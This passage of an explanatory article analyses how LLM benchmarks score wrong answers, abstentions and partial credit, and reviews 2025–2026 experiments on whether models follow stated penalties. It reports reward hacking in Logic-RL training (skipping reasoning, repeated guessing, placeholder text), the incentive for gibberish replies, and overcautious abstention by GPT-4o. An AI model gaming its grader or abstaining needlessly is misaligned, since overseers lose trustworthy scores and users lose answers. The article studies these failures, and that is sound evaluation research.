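Suppose the error penalty is 1 and a model has a 40% chance of giving a partly correct answer. The chance of full correctness it needs depends heavily on how the benchmark treats the middle category:

| Points for a partly correct answer | Chance of full correctness needed |
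|---|---|
| −1 (counted as wrong) | 50% |
| 0 (as in AA-Omniscience) | 30% |
| 0.5 (as in CRAG's human grading) | 20% |
| 1 (counted as correct) | 10% |

Partial credit also changes which answer is best. Suppose a model asked for the heating value of coal coke can give an exact figure or a rounder one. The exact figure has a 60% chance of being correct, the round one has a 95% chance of being partly correct, and each is otherwise wrong. With a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer and half a point for a partly correct one, the exact figure scores 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average and the round one scores 0.95 × 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.425, so the model should give the round one. If partly correct answers scored nothing, the round figure would average −0.05 and the model should give the exact one.

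One scheme from *Check The Scoreboard* gives credit for partial knowledge on multiple-choice questions by having the model list the options to eliminate as wrong. With *n* options, each wrong option eliminated earns 1/(*n* − 1) points, and eliminating the correct one loses a full point. If an option has probability *r* of being correct, eliminating it raises the expected score when (1 − *r*)/(*n* − 1) > *r*, which simplifies to *r* < 1/*n*. With four options, the model should eliminate every option to which it assigns less than a 25% chance of being correct. If it eliminates three, it scores 1 when the remaining option is correct and −1/3 when it is not, the same as under the exam deduction.

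### When a broken reply is the best move

A model that has no way to abstain may still have a way to avoid answering, which is to produce a reply that the grader can't read. If such a reply earns *f* points, it takes the place of the abstention in the break-even formula. A malformed reply is the better choice whenever

*p* < (*f* − *w*) / (*c* − *w*)

If a correct answer scores 1 point, a wrong one −1 and a malformed one 0, a model that is less than 50% sure does best by writing gibberish. The simplest safeguard is to score a malformed reply no higher than a wrong answer, so that gibberish never scores better on average than answering. If the model may abstain, a malformed reply only needs to score less than an abstention.

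This matters most in reinforcement learning, where a program scores a model's replies and training makes high-scoring behavior more common. In *Logic-RL*, Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a model on puzzles about an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. The model must work out who is which and put its reasoning and final answer between separate markers. It gains 1 point for correct formatting and loses 1 for incorrect formatting. It then gains 2 points for a right answer, and loses 1.5 for a wrong answer or 2 for one that is missing or unreadable.

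*Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* (2025), which trains models to reason about what other people believe, uses a gentler scheme inspired by that of Xie and colleagues. It gives 0.1 for correct formatting and another 1 for a right answer. The totals are:

| Reply | Logic-RL | Theory-of-mind training |
|---|---|---|
| Well formatted and right | 3 | 1.1 |
| Well formatted but wrong | −0.5 | 0.1 |
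| Well formatted, but "I don't know" as the answer | −1 | 0.1 |
| Malformed, with no readable answer | −3 | 0 |

Both schemes score a malformed reply below a wrong answer, and neither rewards a model for admitting that it doesn't know. In Logic-RL, "I don't know" scores half a point lower than a wrong answer because the program can't parse it as a solution. In the theory-of-mind training it scores the same as a wrong answer, so any chance of being right makes guessing worthwhile. This does little harm in logic puzzles, where every question has one solution that a model can find by reasoning, but the same rewards would be a poor choice for training a model on obscure facts.

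The large deduction for malformed replies in *Logic-RL* is useful because the model was rarely right on the harder puzzles at first. Before training, it solved 40% of the puzzles with three characters but only 2% of those with seven. If malformed replies had earned 0 in total and everything else had stayed the same, the break-even accuracy would have been (0 + 0.5) / (3 + 0.5), or about 14%. A well-formatted attempt at a seven-character puzzle would have averaged 0.02 × 3 − 0.98 × 0.5 = −0.43 points, so the model would have scored higher with a malformed reply. The same is true of puzzles with five or six characters, where its starting accuracy was 11% and 6%.

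Xie and colleagues saw the model exploit weaknesses in early versions of their rules. It skipped the reasoning, put the reasoning inside the answer, guessed repeatedly, or wrote "thinking process here" where its reasoning should have been. They then tightened the format check, for example by requiring each marker to appear exactly once and in the right order. Training raised average accuracy on puzzles with two to eight characters from 19% to 89%. This shows that the final rewards worked, but not that these exact numbers were necessary.

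### Questions where abstaining is correct

The break-even formula assumes that an answer has some chance of being right, which is not true for every question. A benchmark hosted by the Helmholtz Centre for Infection Research asks models how much they know about 200 species whose Latin names are invented. According to its method page, *Score Calculation*, a model gets 3 points for refusing or answering "NA", 2 for claiming limited knowledge, 1 for intermediate and 0 for extensive. A model's score is its average over all the names.

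The Helmholtz weights reward abstaining the most because it is the only accurate reply to a question about a fake name. Under SimpleQA's usual weights, a model that recognized every name as fake would get zero for accuracy, and so would a model that invented details about all of them. Of the 57 models tested, the best claimed intermediate or extensive knowledge of at most 0.5% of the names, and the worst of about 65%.

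The steps between the levels are still a matter of judgement. A model that claims limited knowledge of every invented species scores 2, the same as a model that refuses two-thirds of the time and claims extensive knowledge the rest, although the second model's false claims are much bolder. The score also can't distinguish a model that recognizes invented names from one that refuses every question about species. An evaluator would have to include real species to tell them apart.

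Mixing real and invented names raises the break-even confidence for both. Suppose a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one loses 1, while an abstention earns 0 for a real name and 1 for an invented one. If a model thinks there is a 10% chance that a name is invented, abstaining earns 0.1 on average. The break-even confidence is then (0.1 + 1) / (1 + 1), or 55%, compared with 50% when every name is real.

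### From costs to weights

Weights are easier to choose if they stand for something measurable. Suppose a magazine uses a model to check historical dates, and only staff time matters (the figures here are invented). A correct answer takes no staff time. If the model abstains, someone spends 10 minutes looking up the date. A wrong answer gets into print and takes 60 minutes to correct. A reply with the right year but no day shortens the search to 4 minutes, and a malformed reply wastes 2 minutes before the usual search begins.

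To turn the costs into weights, subtract each from the cost of an abstention and divide by 10, so that an abstention is worth 0 and a correct answer 1:

| Outcome | Minutes lost | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0 | 1 |
| Partly correct | 4 | 0.6 |
| Abstained | 10 | 0 |
| Malformed | 12 | −0.2 |
| Wrong | 60 | −5 |

With an error penalty of 5, answering breaks even with abstaining at a confidence of 5/6, or about 83%. On the published SimpleQA results, gpt-5-thinking-mini would score 0.22 − 5 × 0.26 = −1.08 and o4-mini 0.24 − 5 × 0.75 = −3.51. Each point is worth 10 minutes, so on questions that hard, using even the better model would take the magazine nearly 11 minutes more per question than looking everything up.

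Now suppose the magazine hires a second reader who catches four out of five wrong dates before printing, after which someone spends the usual 10 minutes finding the right one. The average time lost to a wrong answer falls to 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 60 = 20 minutes. This lowers the error penalty from 5 to 1 and the break-even confidence from 83% to 50%. Although the model and the questions are the same, the magazine should now want the model to answer much more often.

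### Whose costs should count

A public benchmark has thousands of users, errors matter more to some than to others, and its makers know few of them. Guan and colleagues note that how much an error matters depends on the application and is usually unknown. Wei and colleagues call the penalty for wrong answers a "somewhat arbitrary" choice made for a particular use. Kalai and colleagues similarly criticize the net score because its 50% break-even point does not suit every purpose, though they consider it arguably better than the 0% implied by accuracy.

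A benchmark can favor the wrong model if its weights don't match the consequences of errors for the user. Suppose a model is set up for the magazine without a second reader, so it abstains unless its confidence is at least 83%. On a benchmark with a penalty of 1, it gives up an average of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points on every question where its confidence is 60%. An otherwise identical model that answered those questions would score higher, although the magazine would be worse off using it.

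Instead of setting a penalty for errors, an evaluator can limit how often a system may abstain. Guan and colleagues do this for yes-or-no classification, with separate limits for the two classes because, for example, missing a disease may be worse than a false alarm. A limit still implies a penalty, however. If a system withholds its least certain answers until it reaches the limit, and the last one it withholds has a 70% chance of being right, the limit has had the same effect as a break-even confidence of about 70%.

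Kalai and colleagues propose that evaluators state the penalty for a wrong answer in the prompt and repeat the test with several different penalties. They used 0, 1, 3 and 9. Users can then look at the result for the penalty that best matches how bad a wrong answer would be for them. If the prompt doesn't state the penalty, models that abstain more often do better when it happens to be high and worse when it happens to be low. If the prompt does state it, a model can get the best average score at every penalty by answering only when its confidence is above the break-even point, provided it can judge its confidence well enough.

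This seems a good answer to the objection that any fixed penalty is arbitrary, but the result still depends partly on the evaluator's preferences. Someone has to choose which penalties to test and, to produce a single ranking, decide how much each one counts. The same penalty also usually applies to every question in a run, although a mistake can do more harm on some questions than on others. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) allows for such variation with a version of Chow's rule in which each case has its own rejection cost and therefore its own threshold. But according to *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, researchers usually assume that the cost is constant.

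Kalai and colleagues also concede that leaving the penalty unstated is more realistic, because people rarely give a confidence threshold when they ask a question. If the unstated penalties were suited to each question, the test could measure whether a model recognizes how serious an error would be, though they expect the different harms to be hard to assess. For example, someone who asks a chatbot for the largest safe dose of paracetamol won't say how harmful a wrong answer would be, so the model has to recognize for itself that it shouldn't guess.

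## Do models adjust when told the penalties?

A model told how many points each outcome is worth can answer only when its confidence is above the break-even point. Benchmarks that penalize errors have usually applied the penalty only during scoring, so models could not adjust to it. In 2026 several research groups put the scoring rule in the prompt instead. Some models then abstained more as the error penalty rose, while others hardly changed their behavior.

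### Open rubrics

Kalai and colleagues call a question an open rubric if it makes clear to the test-taker how the grader will score errors and abstentions, and a closed rubric if it does not. In their experiment, they added a short text to each question. For a threshold of 75%, the text begins "Abstain if probability of being correct is < 75%" and gives an abstention three-quarters of the credit for a correct answer. For a threshold of zero, they told the model never to abstain.

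When Kalai and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to guess, its abstentions on SimpleQA fell from 63.2% of questions to 1.5%. Its accuracy rose only from 16.0% to 21.8%, so roughly 9% of the extra answers were right. The model had evidently been abstaining on questions it would mostly have got wrong. But guessing on demand is easier than adjusting to a stated penalty, because it doesn't require a model to judge its own confidence.

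### Four frontier models

In their main experiment, Kalai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions, with error penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 (thresholds of 0%, 50%, 75% and 90%). They also tested a simple method for reducing hallucinations, in which the model answers each question twice, independently, and then judges whether the answers are consistent. If they are, the system gives the first answer. Otherwise, it abstains.

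The table gives mean scores for penalties of 0 and 1. In the "no rule" columns, the prompt contained only the question, and the penalty affected only the scoring.

| Model | No rule, penalty 0 | No rule, penalty 1 | Rule stated, penalty 0 | Rule stated, penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with check | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
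| GPT-5 with check | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| Grok 4 with check | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.46 | 0.14 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with check | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.47 | 0.17 |

When no rule was stated, the consistency check lowered the accuracy of all four models. It lowered GPT-5's accuracy by 7 percentage points but cut its wrong answers from 44% to 14% of all questions (the share of wrong answers is the difference between the first two scores). A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the check. When the rule was stated, the check raised every model's score at every penalty, including zero.

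At a penalty of zero, abstaining is pointless, so Kalai and colleagues replaced the check with a prompt that picks the better of the two answers. The improvement of one or two points there therefore comes from having a second attempt, not from caution. At a penalty of 1, the check helped all four models even when nobody had told them about the penalty. So penalizing errors is enough to make the check worth adopting, and stating the penalty lets the same system guess in one setting and abstain in another.

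Stating the rule also improved the models' scores without the check. At a penalty of 1, the gains ranged from 0.03 (Gemini 3 Pro) to 0.20 (Grok 4). The models generally abstained more as the threshold rose, but not nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question.

Kalai and colleagues interpret the negative scores as strong overconfidence. But the same scores could come from a model that estimates its chances of being right fairly well and fails to compare them with the threshold.

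### Small open models and the "I abstain" line

Moon designed an experiment to separate these possibilities, using the same wording of the rule for twelve checkpoints, or saved versions, of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The experiment tested each model after training on example replies, after training on preferences between replies, and as released. The questions came from TriviaQA and PopQA, two collections of short factual questions.

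At a threshold of 75%, all twelve checkpoints scored below zero, from −0.23 to −1.08. Moon then added the line that limits replies to an answer or "I abstain". The table shows the percentage of questions on which models abstained with and without that line, and includes the two larger models for comparison.

| Models | Prompt | No rule | Threshold 50% | Threshold 75% | Threshold 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
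| Mean of 12 checkpoints | Without the line | 4 | 24 | 20 | 19 |
| Mean of 12 checkpoints | With the line | 54 | 93 | 91 | 92 |
| OLMo 3.1 (32 billion) | Without the line | 9 | 66 | 67 | 66 |
| OLMo 3.1 (32 billion) | With the line | 57 | 79 | 80 | 80 |
| Phi-4 (14 billion) | Without the line | 6 | 17 | 16 | 14 |
| Phi-4 (14 billion) | With the line | 18 | 38 | 40 | 41 |

At a 75% threshold, the line raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. Abstention should rise with the threshold, but raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered it by 0.8 percentage points with the line and by 5.5 points without it.

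A ceiling effect could explain part of the flatness, since a model that abstains on 93% of questions at the lowest threshold can't abstain much more. But Moon found similar flatness in models that abstained less. With the line, Phi-4 and three others abstained on between 38% and 66% of questions, and the higher threshold raised their abstention rates by at most 3.4 percentage points.

Rewording the prompt affected abstention far more than changing the threshold did. With the threshold at 75%, two paraphrases of the rule produced abstention rates of 10% and 35%. A request for a brief answer produced 9%, and a line that permitted abstention without giving a threshold produced 55%. An evaluator who reported only the abstention rate could therefore make the same models look reckless or careful by choosing the wording.

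### Abstaining more and following the threshold

Moon therefore looked beyond the abstention rate and compared each checkpoint's decisions on the same questions at five thresholds. If a model's belief about an answer doesn't depend on the threshold, it should not decline a question at 50% and answer it at 90%. Without the "I abstain" line, checkpoints broke this rule on between 1.4% and 40.1% of questions, with an average of 13.5%. Some of these reversals could be noise, and stating a threshold might change what a model believes, but a model that simply compared a fixed belief with the threshold would produce none.

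With the line, reversals were rarer, at 0.2% to 7.6%. That pattern fits a model that estimates nearly all its answers are less than 50% likely to be right, and those estimates would justify abstaining at every threshold. They would still be poor estimates, because Moon could answer 46% of the same questions at the 50% threshold by filtering the models' best guesses with calibrated confidence, and 71% of those answers were right.

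In another test, the model no longer had to estimate the probability that its answer was correct. Moon showed each checkpoint one of its own answers, stated the probability that it was correct (80%, for example), added the scoring rule, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. At 80%, a model that follows the rule gives the answer when the threshold is 50% and abstains when it is 90%. Under both thresholds, it abstains at 40% and answers at 95%.

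Responsiveness is the change in a model's readiness to answer in cases where the threshold should matter, minus the change in cases where it should not. It equals 1 for a model that follows the rule perfectly and 0 for one that ignores the threshold. The twelve checkpoints averaged 0.037. Failure to compare the stated probability with the threshold explains only part of this low score, because the Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 checkpoints relied on their own assessment of the answer about as much as on the stated probability. When no real question was attached, the average rose to 0.182.

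Two larger models did better here, with 0.46 for Qwen3-14B and 0.31 for Phi-4. But in the ordinary test with the "I abstain" line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed their abstention rate by only about three points. Evidently, a model that can apply a threshold to a number it is given won't necessarily apply it to its own answers.

### Rewards for abstaining and penalties for errors

A prompt can discourage guessing by stating a penalty for errors or a reward for abstaining. The two are equivalent in theory, but Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *I-CALM* that models respond to them very differently. They gave GPT-5 mini questions from PopQA, asked for its confidence, and stated the points for a correct answer, an error and an abstention. Whenever it abstained, they made it give a best guess to see whether the abstention had prevented an error.

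The table shows the results of multiplying one of the three payoffs by 100. The formula for any three weights gives the break-even confidence.

| Right | Wrong | Abstain | Break-even confidence | Share of given answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 0.4 | 70% | 41.8% |
| 100 | −1 | 0.4 | 1.4% | 44.5% |
| 1 | −100 | 0.4 | 99.4% | 42.5% |
| 1 | −1 | 40 | Never answer | 28.5% |

Raising the penalty from 1 to 100 should have stopped nearly all answers, but the error rate stayed about the same. Raising the reward for abstaining from 0.4 to 40 had a large effect. Abstaining then earned forty times as much as a right answer, so the best policy was never to answer, but GPT-5 mini still gave 68% of the answers it would have got right, down from 90% under the original payoffs.

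Zong and colleagues saw more abstention with a penalty of 1 than with none, but the size of the penalty seems to matter much less than its presence. Moon suggests that the same may be true of the reward for abstaining. That would reconcile the two experiments, because the threshold in Moon's prompts is also the reward for abstaining, and raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 had no effect.

The full I-CALM prompt also includes five principles, such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence. Given the full prompt, GPT-5 mini answered 56% of the questions and got 36% of those wrong. Without the payoffs, it answered 76% and got 43% of those wrong. Without the request for confidence, it answered only 25% and got 26% of those wrong, and it withheld many more right answers. A plain instruction to say "I don't know" when uncertain had a less predictable effect. With that instruction,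 GPT-5 mini answered 29% of the questions, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 70%, and Llama 3 8B just 0.2%.

In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used a test called RiskEval, in which they varied only the penalty for a wrong answer, from 0.1 to 100. They gave ten models, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2, questions from Humanity's Last Exam and two other benchmarks in science and mathematics. How often the models abstained barely changed as the penalty rose. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure, yet the models still answered almost every question. Their stated confidence didn't change either, but it shouldn't have, because the penalty doesn't affect whether an answer is right.

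The prompt may have contributed to this result. It offered "ABSTAIN" as an option worth 0 points but also told the model to provide its best answer. Wang and colleagues tried a second version, which added that a model without enough confidence should abstain to avoid the penalty, and the effect was negligible. However, the second version still told the model to provide its best answer, and neither version gave the break-even confidence.

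### A threshold without points

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave models a confidence threshold in the prompt instead of points. They turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into multiple choice with four answers and told the models to choose a fifth option, abstaining, if their confidence was below the threshold. As the threshold rose from 0% to 100% in steps of ten, GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B all abstained more.

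GPT-4o was too cautious. According to the model that Kumaran and colleagues fitted to its decisions, when GPT-4o was 80% confident in an answer, it was as likely to abstain as to answer at a threshold of only 46%, though it should have kept answering up to 80%. Moon points out that it abstained on 47% of the questions at a threshold of 10%. Even a blind guess among four options has a 25% chance of being right, so it had no reason to abstain at that threshold. The fifth option may have encouraged this, because choosing it meant asking a better-informed model for advice, which sounds more useful than giving up.

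Gemma 3 hardly adjusted to the threshold in the original prompt, abstaining on fewer than 5% of questions at every threshold below 80%. Kumaran and colleagues had another model write 20 paraphrases of the prompt and used the one that made Gemma abstain on every question at a threshold of 100%. This shows that Gemma can respond to a threshold, but not that it would do so with ordinary wording.

They also tested whether internal confidence drives the decision to abstain. They recorded Gemma's internal activity on questions where it was sure and questions where it was unsure, then added or subtracted the average difference while the model processed new questions. The abstention rate ranged from 66.5% with the strongest push toward doubt to 7.0% with the strongest push toward confidence. The test is slightly circular because they defined "sure" by how far the probability of the best option exceeded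 that of the abstention option, so the difference may reflect a tendency to abstain as well as doubt about the answer. Still, in all four models, confidence measured before abstention was an option predicted which questions they later declined. When models fail to follow a threshold, the cause is therefore probably not that they lack a usable sense of confidence.

### Why the results differ

The five experiments differ in so many ways that no single explanation is likely to cover them.

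| Experiment | Models | Questions | What the prompt stated | Effect on abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalai and colleagues | Four frontier models | SimpleQA, free text | Threshold and reward for abstaining | Rose, but too little |
| Moon | Twelve checkpoints, 3 to 8 billion parameters | TriviaQA and PopQA, free text | Threshold and reward for abstaining | None, or a slight fall |
| Zong and colleagues | GPT-5 mini | PopQA, free text | Points for each outcome | Rose with the reward, hardly with the penalty |
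| Wang and colleagues | Ten models, large and small | Hard science and mathematics, school mathematics | Points for each outcome | Almost none |
| Kumaran and colleagues | GPT-4o and three open models | SimpleQA, multiple choice | Threshold only | Rose, too much in GPT-4o |

The contrast between the frontier models and the small ones probably reflects the models themselves. Moon also ran the four released models on 200 questions from SimpleQA Verified, with the wording that Kalai and colleagues used. Like the frontier models, they scored below zero at 75% and 90%, but none abstained detectably more at 90%. The questions were nearly the same and the wording was the same, so the main remaining difference is the models, though 200 questions may be too few to detect a small change.

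Differences between models can't explain all the variation in results, because GPT-5-mini behaved differently across three of the experiments. It stopped abstaining when Kalai and colleagues told it to guess, and abstained more when Zong and colleagues raised the reward for abstaining. It barely reacted to the penalties that Wang and colleagues stated, which left it to work out when abstaining was worthwhile. Besides these differences in the prompts, the type of question may matter. On a mathematics problem, a model has usually worked out an answer before deciding whether to give it, which might make it more reluctant to abstain than on a question about an obscure date. Nobody has yet tested this by changing only the questions.

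### Training on the score

Training might make a model follow the penalty when instructions don't. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) tests this with Qwen3-14B. The prompt states a threshold *t*, and a right answer earns 1 − *t*, a wrong one −*t* and an abstention 0. At a threshold of 85%, the scores are 0.15, −0.85 and 0. These are the usual weights multiplied by 1 − *t*, so the break-even confidence is still *t*. The gap between right and wrong is always 1 point, which keeps the strictest thresholds from dominating the training.

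In the reinforcement learning runs, the model wrote eight replies to each question, and training made those that scored above average more likely. Terven and colleagues trained with thresholds of 60%, 75% and 90% and tested with 65% and 85%. They ran four variants of the training three times each and compared them with two systems that leave the answering model unchanged and decide afterwards whether to show its answer. The table averages over both test thresholds. NQ-Open is a second set of factual questions, not used in training.

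| Method | TriviaQA score | TriviaQA questions answered | Wrong among answers | NQ-Open score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, threshold in prompt | −0.141 | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.279 |
| Best training variant | 0.009 | 27.6% | 22.1% | −0.023 |
| Same variant, fixed penalty in training | −0.027 | 46.3% | 31.0% | −0.077 |
| Calibrated confidence filter | 0.024 | 20.2% | 23.0% | −0.031 |
| Trained answer selector | 0.042 | 30.9% | 14.5% | −0.012 |
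| Always abstain | 0 | 0% | n/a | 0 |

Training removed most of the original model's losses, mainly by making it answer far less often, but it did little to make the model follow the threshold. When the threshold rose from 65% to 85%, the share of questions answered fell by 2.0 percentage points in the best variant and by 2.2 points in the variant trained with a fixed penalty regardless of what the prompt stated. The advantage of the varying penalty over the fixed one was inconsistent, at 0.051, 0.075 and −0.019 in the three runs.

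One difficulty with the method, which Terven and colleagues point out, is that the model can learn about the penalty only when its replies to a question include both answers and abstentions. Training uses each reply's score minus the average score of the other replies to the same question. If all eight replies are answers, each scores either 1 − *t* or −*t*, so changing the threshold *t* shifts all eight scores by the same amount and leaves the differences between them unchanged.

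The same arithmetic suggests how training could go wrong in the other direction. If all eight replies are abstentions, they all earn 0, so the scores provide no signal for changing the model. A model with a negative average score can also raise it to zero by abstaining on everything. Moon cites a 2026 paper by Che and colleagues, which found that reinforcement learning with abstention as an option can collapse into always abstaining.

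The training score still matters. In an earlier experiment, Terven and colleagues trained the same model with 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, as most benchmarks do. Tested on TriviaQA with penalties for errors, it averaged −0.133, while a model trained with penalties averaged 0.034. This result is more direct evidence than the benchmark surveys that rewarding only right answers leads to guessing. Terven and colleagues also describe TruthRL, which trains models with a fixed three-level reward for right answers, abstentions and errors. Its reported gains come from different data and a model-based grader, so they don't show whether the same reward would have worked better here.

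Moon tried a more direct method on the released version of OLMo 3. It trained the model on examples that gave an answer only if the estimated chance of being right was above the stated threshold, using thresholds of 50% and 90%. The model then answered 31% of questions at a 50% threshold but only 17% at 30%, where it should have answered more. Adding examples at two more thresholds corrected the order, and the model answered 64% at 30%, 27% at 50% and 5% at 75%. But when Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt, the share answered at 75% rose to 93%.

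### Applying the threshold outside the model

An evaluator or developer can also take the decision away from the model. The model gives its best answer to every question, a second step estimates the chance that the answer is right, and a program shows the answer only if the estimate is above the threshold. Raising the threshold then cannot increase the number of answers shown.

The estimate often comes from P(True), a method in which the system asks the model whether its own answer is correct and reads the output probability of "true". This probability is usually too high, so it needs calibration on questions with known answers. In Terven and colleagues' experiment, the filter using raw estimates let through 71% of TriviaQA answers and scored −0.075. After calibration on 500 questions, it let through 20% and scored 0.024. At the 85% threshold, though, it let through only two of 2,000 answers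 because the estimates rarely went that high.

Terven and colleagues' answer selector replaces P(True) with a better predictor of whether an answer is right, a separate copy of the model trained on 8,000 answers marked right or wrong. At 85% the selector showed about 21% of the answers, of which 11% were wrong. Training took 1.9 hours of computing time for three runs, compared with 23.7 hours for the twelve reinforcement learning runs, though the two kinds of training had different budgets. The study's best result came from training a model to predict which answers are right and having a program apply the threshold.

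A model's stated confidence can also serve as the estimate. Wang and colleagues applied the break-even threshold to the confidence each model had already given. On Humanity's Last Exam with penalties of 10 or more, this raised the scores of all ten models. GPT-5-nano went from −0.69 to just below zero and Gemini 3 Flash from −0.52 to −0.17 (scores are divided by 1 plus the penalty). All ten still scored below zero because their stated confidence was too high.

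Calibration also doesn't carry over reliably to new questions. Both the filter and the selector scored below zero on NQ-Open when calibrated on TriviaQA. Grading errors may explain some of that loss. A human review of 150 replies found 40 right answers that exact matching had marked wrong, and correcting them brought the selector's score to −0.004, too close to zero to distinguish from always abstaining. Moon saw a clearer failure when a filter calibrated on TriviaQA answered 29% of PopQA questions at a threshold of 75% and scored below always abstaining. The filter calibrated on PopQA was overly cautious on TriviaQA but still scored well at a threshold of 50%.

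Training may have an advantage when the penalty for errors is high. Moon cites a 2025 paper by Mohamadi and colleagues in which separate models, each trained for one penalty, did better than an external threshold at high penalties. A single model trained to read the penalty from the prompt responded only weakly to it. Training for a specific penalty could therefore make sense when that penalty is known in advance and expected to stay the same.

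When a benchmark applies the threshold outside the model, it scores the model together with its filter, so a model that ignores stated penalties can do as well as one that follows them. That is reasonable if users will get the same filter, but the score can't show whether the model would decline to answer on its own.

### When nobody states a penalty

Kalai and colleagues concede that closed rubrics, which don't tell the model the penalties, are closer to real use. In their results with an error penalty of 1, GPT-5 scored 0.18 when it was told the penalty and 0.05 when it wasn't. This suggests that a benchmark stating the penalty would overestimate how well GPT-5 handles ordinary questions on which an error does just as much harm.

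Training on stated rules may not help with ordinary questions either. The OLMo 3 model that Moon trained to abstain below a threshold abstained less than it had before training when the prompt gave no rule. Its training examples for prompts without a rule always contained an answer, so it learned to treat the rule as the signal to abstain.

A company that builds a product on a model can state the penalty on its users' behalf, in the instructions that accompany every question. This would suit a tool for checking drug doses, where nearly every error is serious. It is less useful for a general chatbot, because the appropriate penalty changes when one question is about a drug dose and the next is about a film title.

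## Combining the categories into one number

A model's test results include at least three counts, for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, but a leaderboard sorts models by one number. Evaluators use several formulas to combine the counts. The table applies seven formulas to OpenAI's SimpleQA results for gpt-5-thinking-mini (22 right, 26 wrong and 52 abstentions per 100 questions) and o4-mini (24, 75 and 1). In the table, *n* is the number of questions, *c* the number answered correctly, *i* the number answered wrongly, and *A* the number attempted (*c* + *i*).

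| Measure | Formula | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | *c* / *n* | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Weighted average, error penalty 1 | (*c* − *i*) / *n* | −0.04 | −0.51 |
| Weighted average, error penalty 3 | (*c* − 3*i*) / *n* | −0.56 | −2.01 |
| Accuracy among attempted questions | *c* / *A* | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| F-score | 2*c* / (*n* + *A*) | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| c@1 | (*c* / *n*) × (1 + (*n* − *A*) / *n*) | 0.33 | 0.24 |
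| Hallucination rate (lower is better) | *i* / (*n* − *c*) | 0.33 | 0.99 |

Only accuracy puts o4-mini ahead. The other six formulas give the same order, but they differ greatly in how confident a model should be before it answers. Suppose a model replaces one abstention with an answer that has probability *p* of being right. The break-even *p*, above which the model's expected score goes up, is the same for every model under a weighted average, but under the last four formulas it depends on how the model did on the rest of the test.

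### Weighted averages and accuracy among attempted questions

Wei and colleagues say that a weighted average avoids the loophole they found in the F-score, as long as the evaluator is willing to pick a penalty.

But the scale changes with the penalty. The lowest possible average is −1 at a penalty of 1 and −3 at a penalty of 3, so the drop from −0.04 to −0.56 doesn't mean that gpt-5-thinking-mini behaved worse. Some evaluators report a total instead of an average. Nogueira and colleagues add up the points over their 30 mathematics problems, so a perfect score is 30, and their totals aren't directly comparable with those from a longer test.

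Very different results can also produce the same weighted average. A model with 48 right answers and 52 wrong ones would never abstain and would get more than twice as many questions right as gpt-5-thinking-mini, yet both would score −0.04 at a penalty of 1. A net score of 0 is even less informative, because it can come from a model that is right half the time or from one that never answers.

Accuracy among attempted questions, which Wei and colleagues call "correct given attempted", tells a user how far to trust an answer once the model has given one. Slightly under half of gpt-5-thinking-mini's answers were right, compared with about a quarter of o4-mini's. One more answer raises this figure on average when

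(*c* + *p*) / (*A* + 1) > *c* / *A*, which simplifies to *p* > *c* / *A*

Any answer that is less likely to be right than the model's average answer lowers the score. A model could do best by answering only the question it is most likely to get right. On SimpleQA, one right answer and 4,325 abstentions would give 100%. The score therefore means little without coverage, the share of questions answered, which was 48% for gpt-5-thinking-mini and 99% for o4-mini.

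### The F-score and its moving threshold

Accuracy favors a model that answers everything, and accuracy among attempted questions favors one that answers almost nothing. Wei and colleagues combine the two in an F-score, which is their harmonic mean. The harmonic mean of two numbers is 2 divided by the sum of their reciprocals, and it lies closer to the smaller number than an ordinary average does. Here it gives

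F = 2 / (*n*/*c* + *A*/*c*) = 2*c* / (*n* + *A*)

The F-score is 44/148, or 0.30, for gpt-5-thinking-mini and 48/199, or 0.24, for o4-mini. If a model answers every question, its F-score equals its accuracy.

One more answer increases *A* by 1 and increases *c* by *p* on average. The expected F-score goes up when

2(*c* + *p*) / (*n* + *A* + 1) > 2*c* / (*n* + *A*)

Multiplying out and cancelling leaves *p*(*n* + *A*) > *c*, so answering pays when

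*p* > *c* / (*n* + *A*) = F/2

The break-even confidence, half the model's own F-score, is about 15% for gpt-5-thinking-mini and 12% for o4-mini. A weighted average would give the same thresholds with error penalties of only about 0.17 and 0.14, respectively. Wei and colleagues, who credit Adam Kalai with pointing out the problem, prove a weaker result, that a guess with more than a 50% chance of being right always raises the expected F-score. This follows because F can't exceed 1, so the break-even confidence can't exceed 50%. On a hard test, where F-scores are low, the threshold is far below 50%, so the incentive to guess is stronger than their result suggests.

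Two hypothetical models show why a moving threshold is awkward. On a 100-question test, Model A is 95% sure of 10 answers and 40% sure of the other 90. Model B is 95% sure of 90 answers and 40% sure of the other 10. Both models' confidence matches their accuracy exactly.

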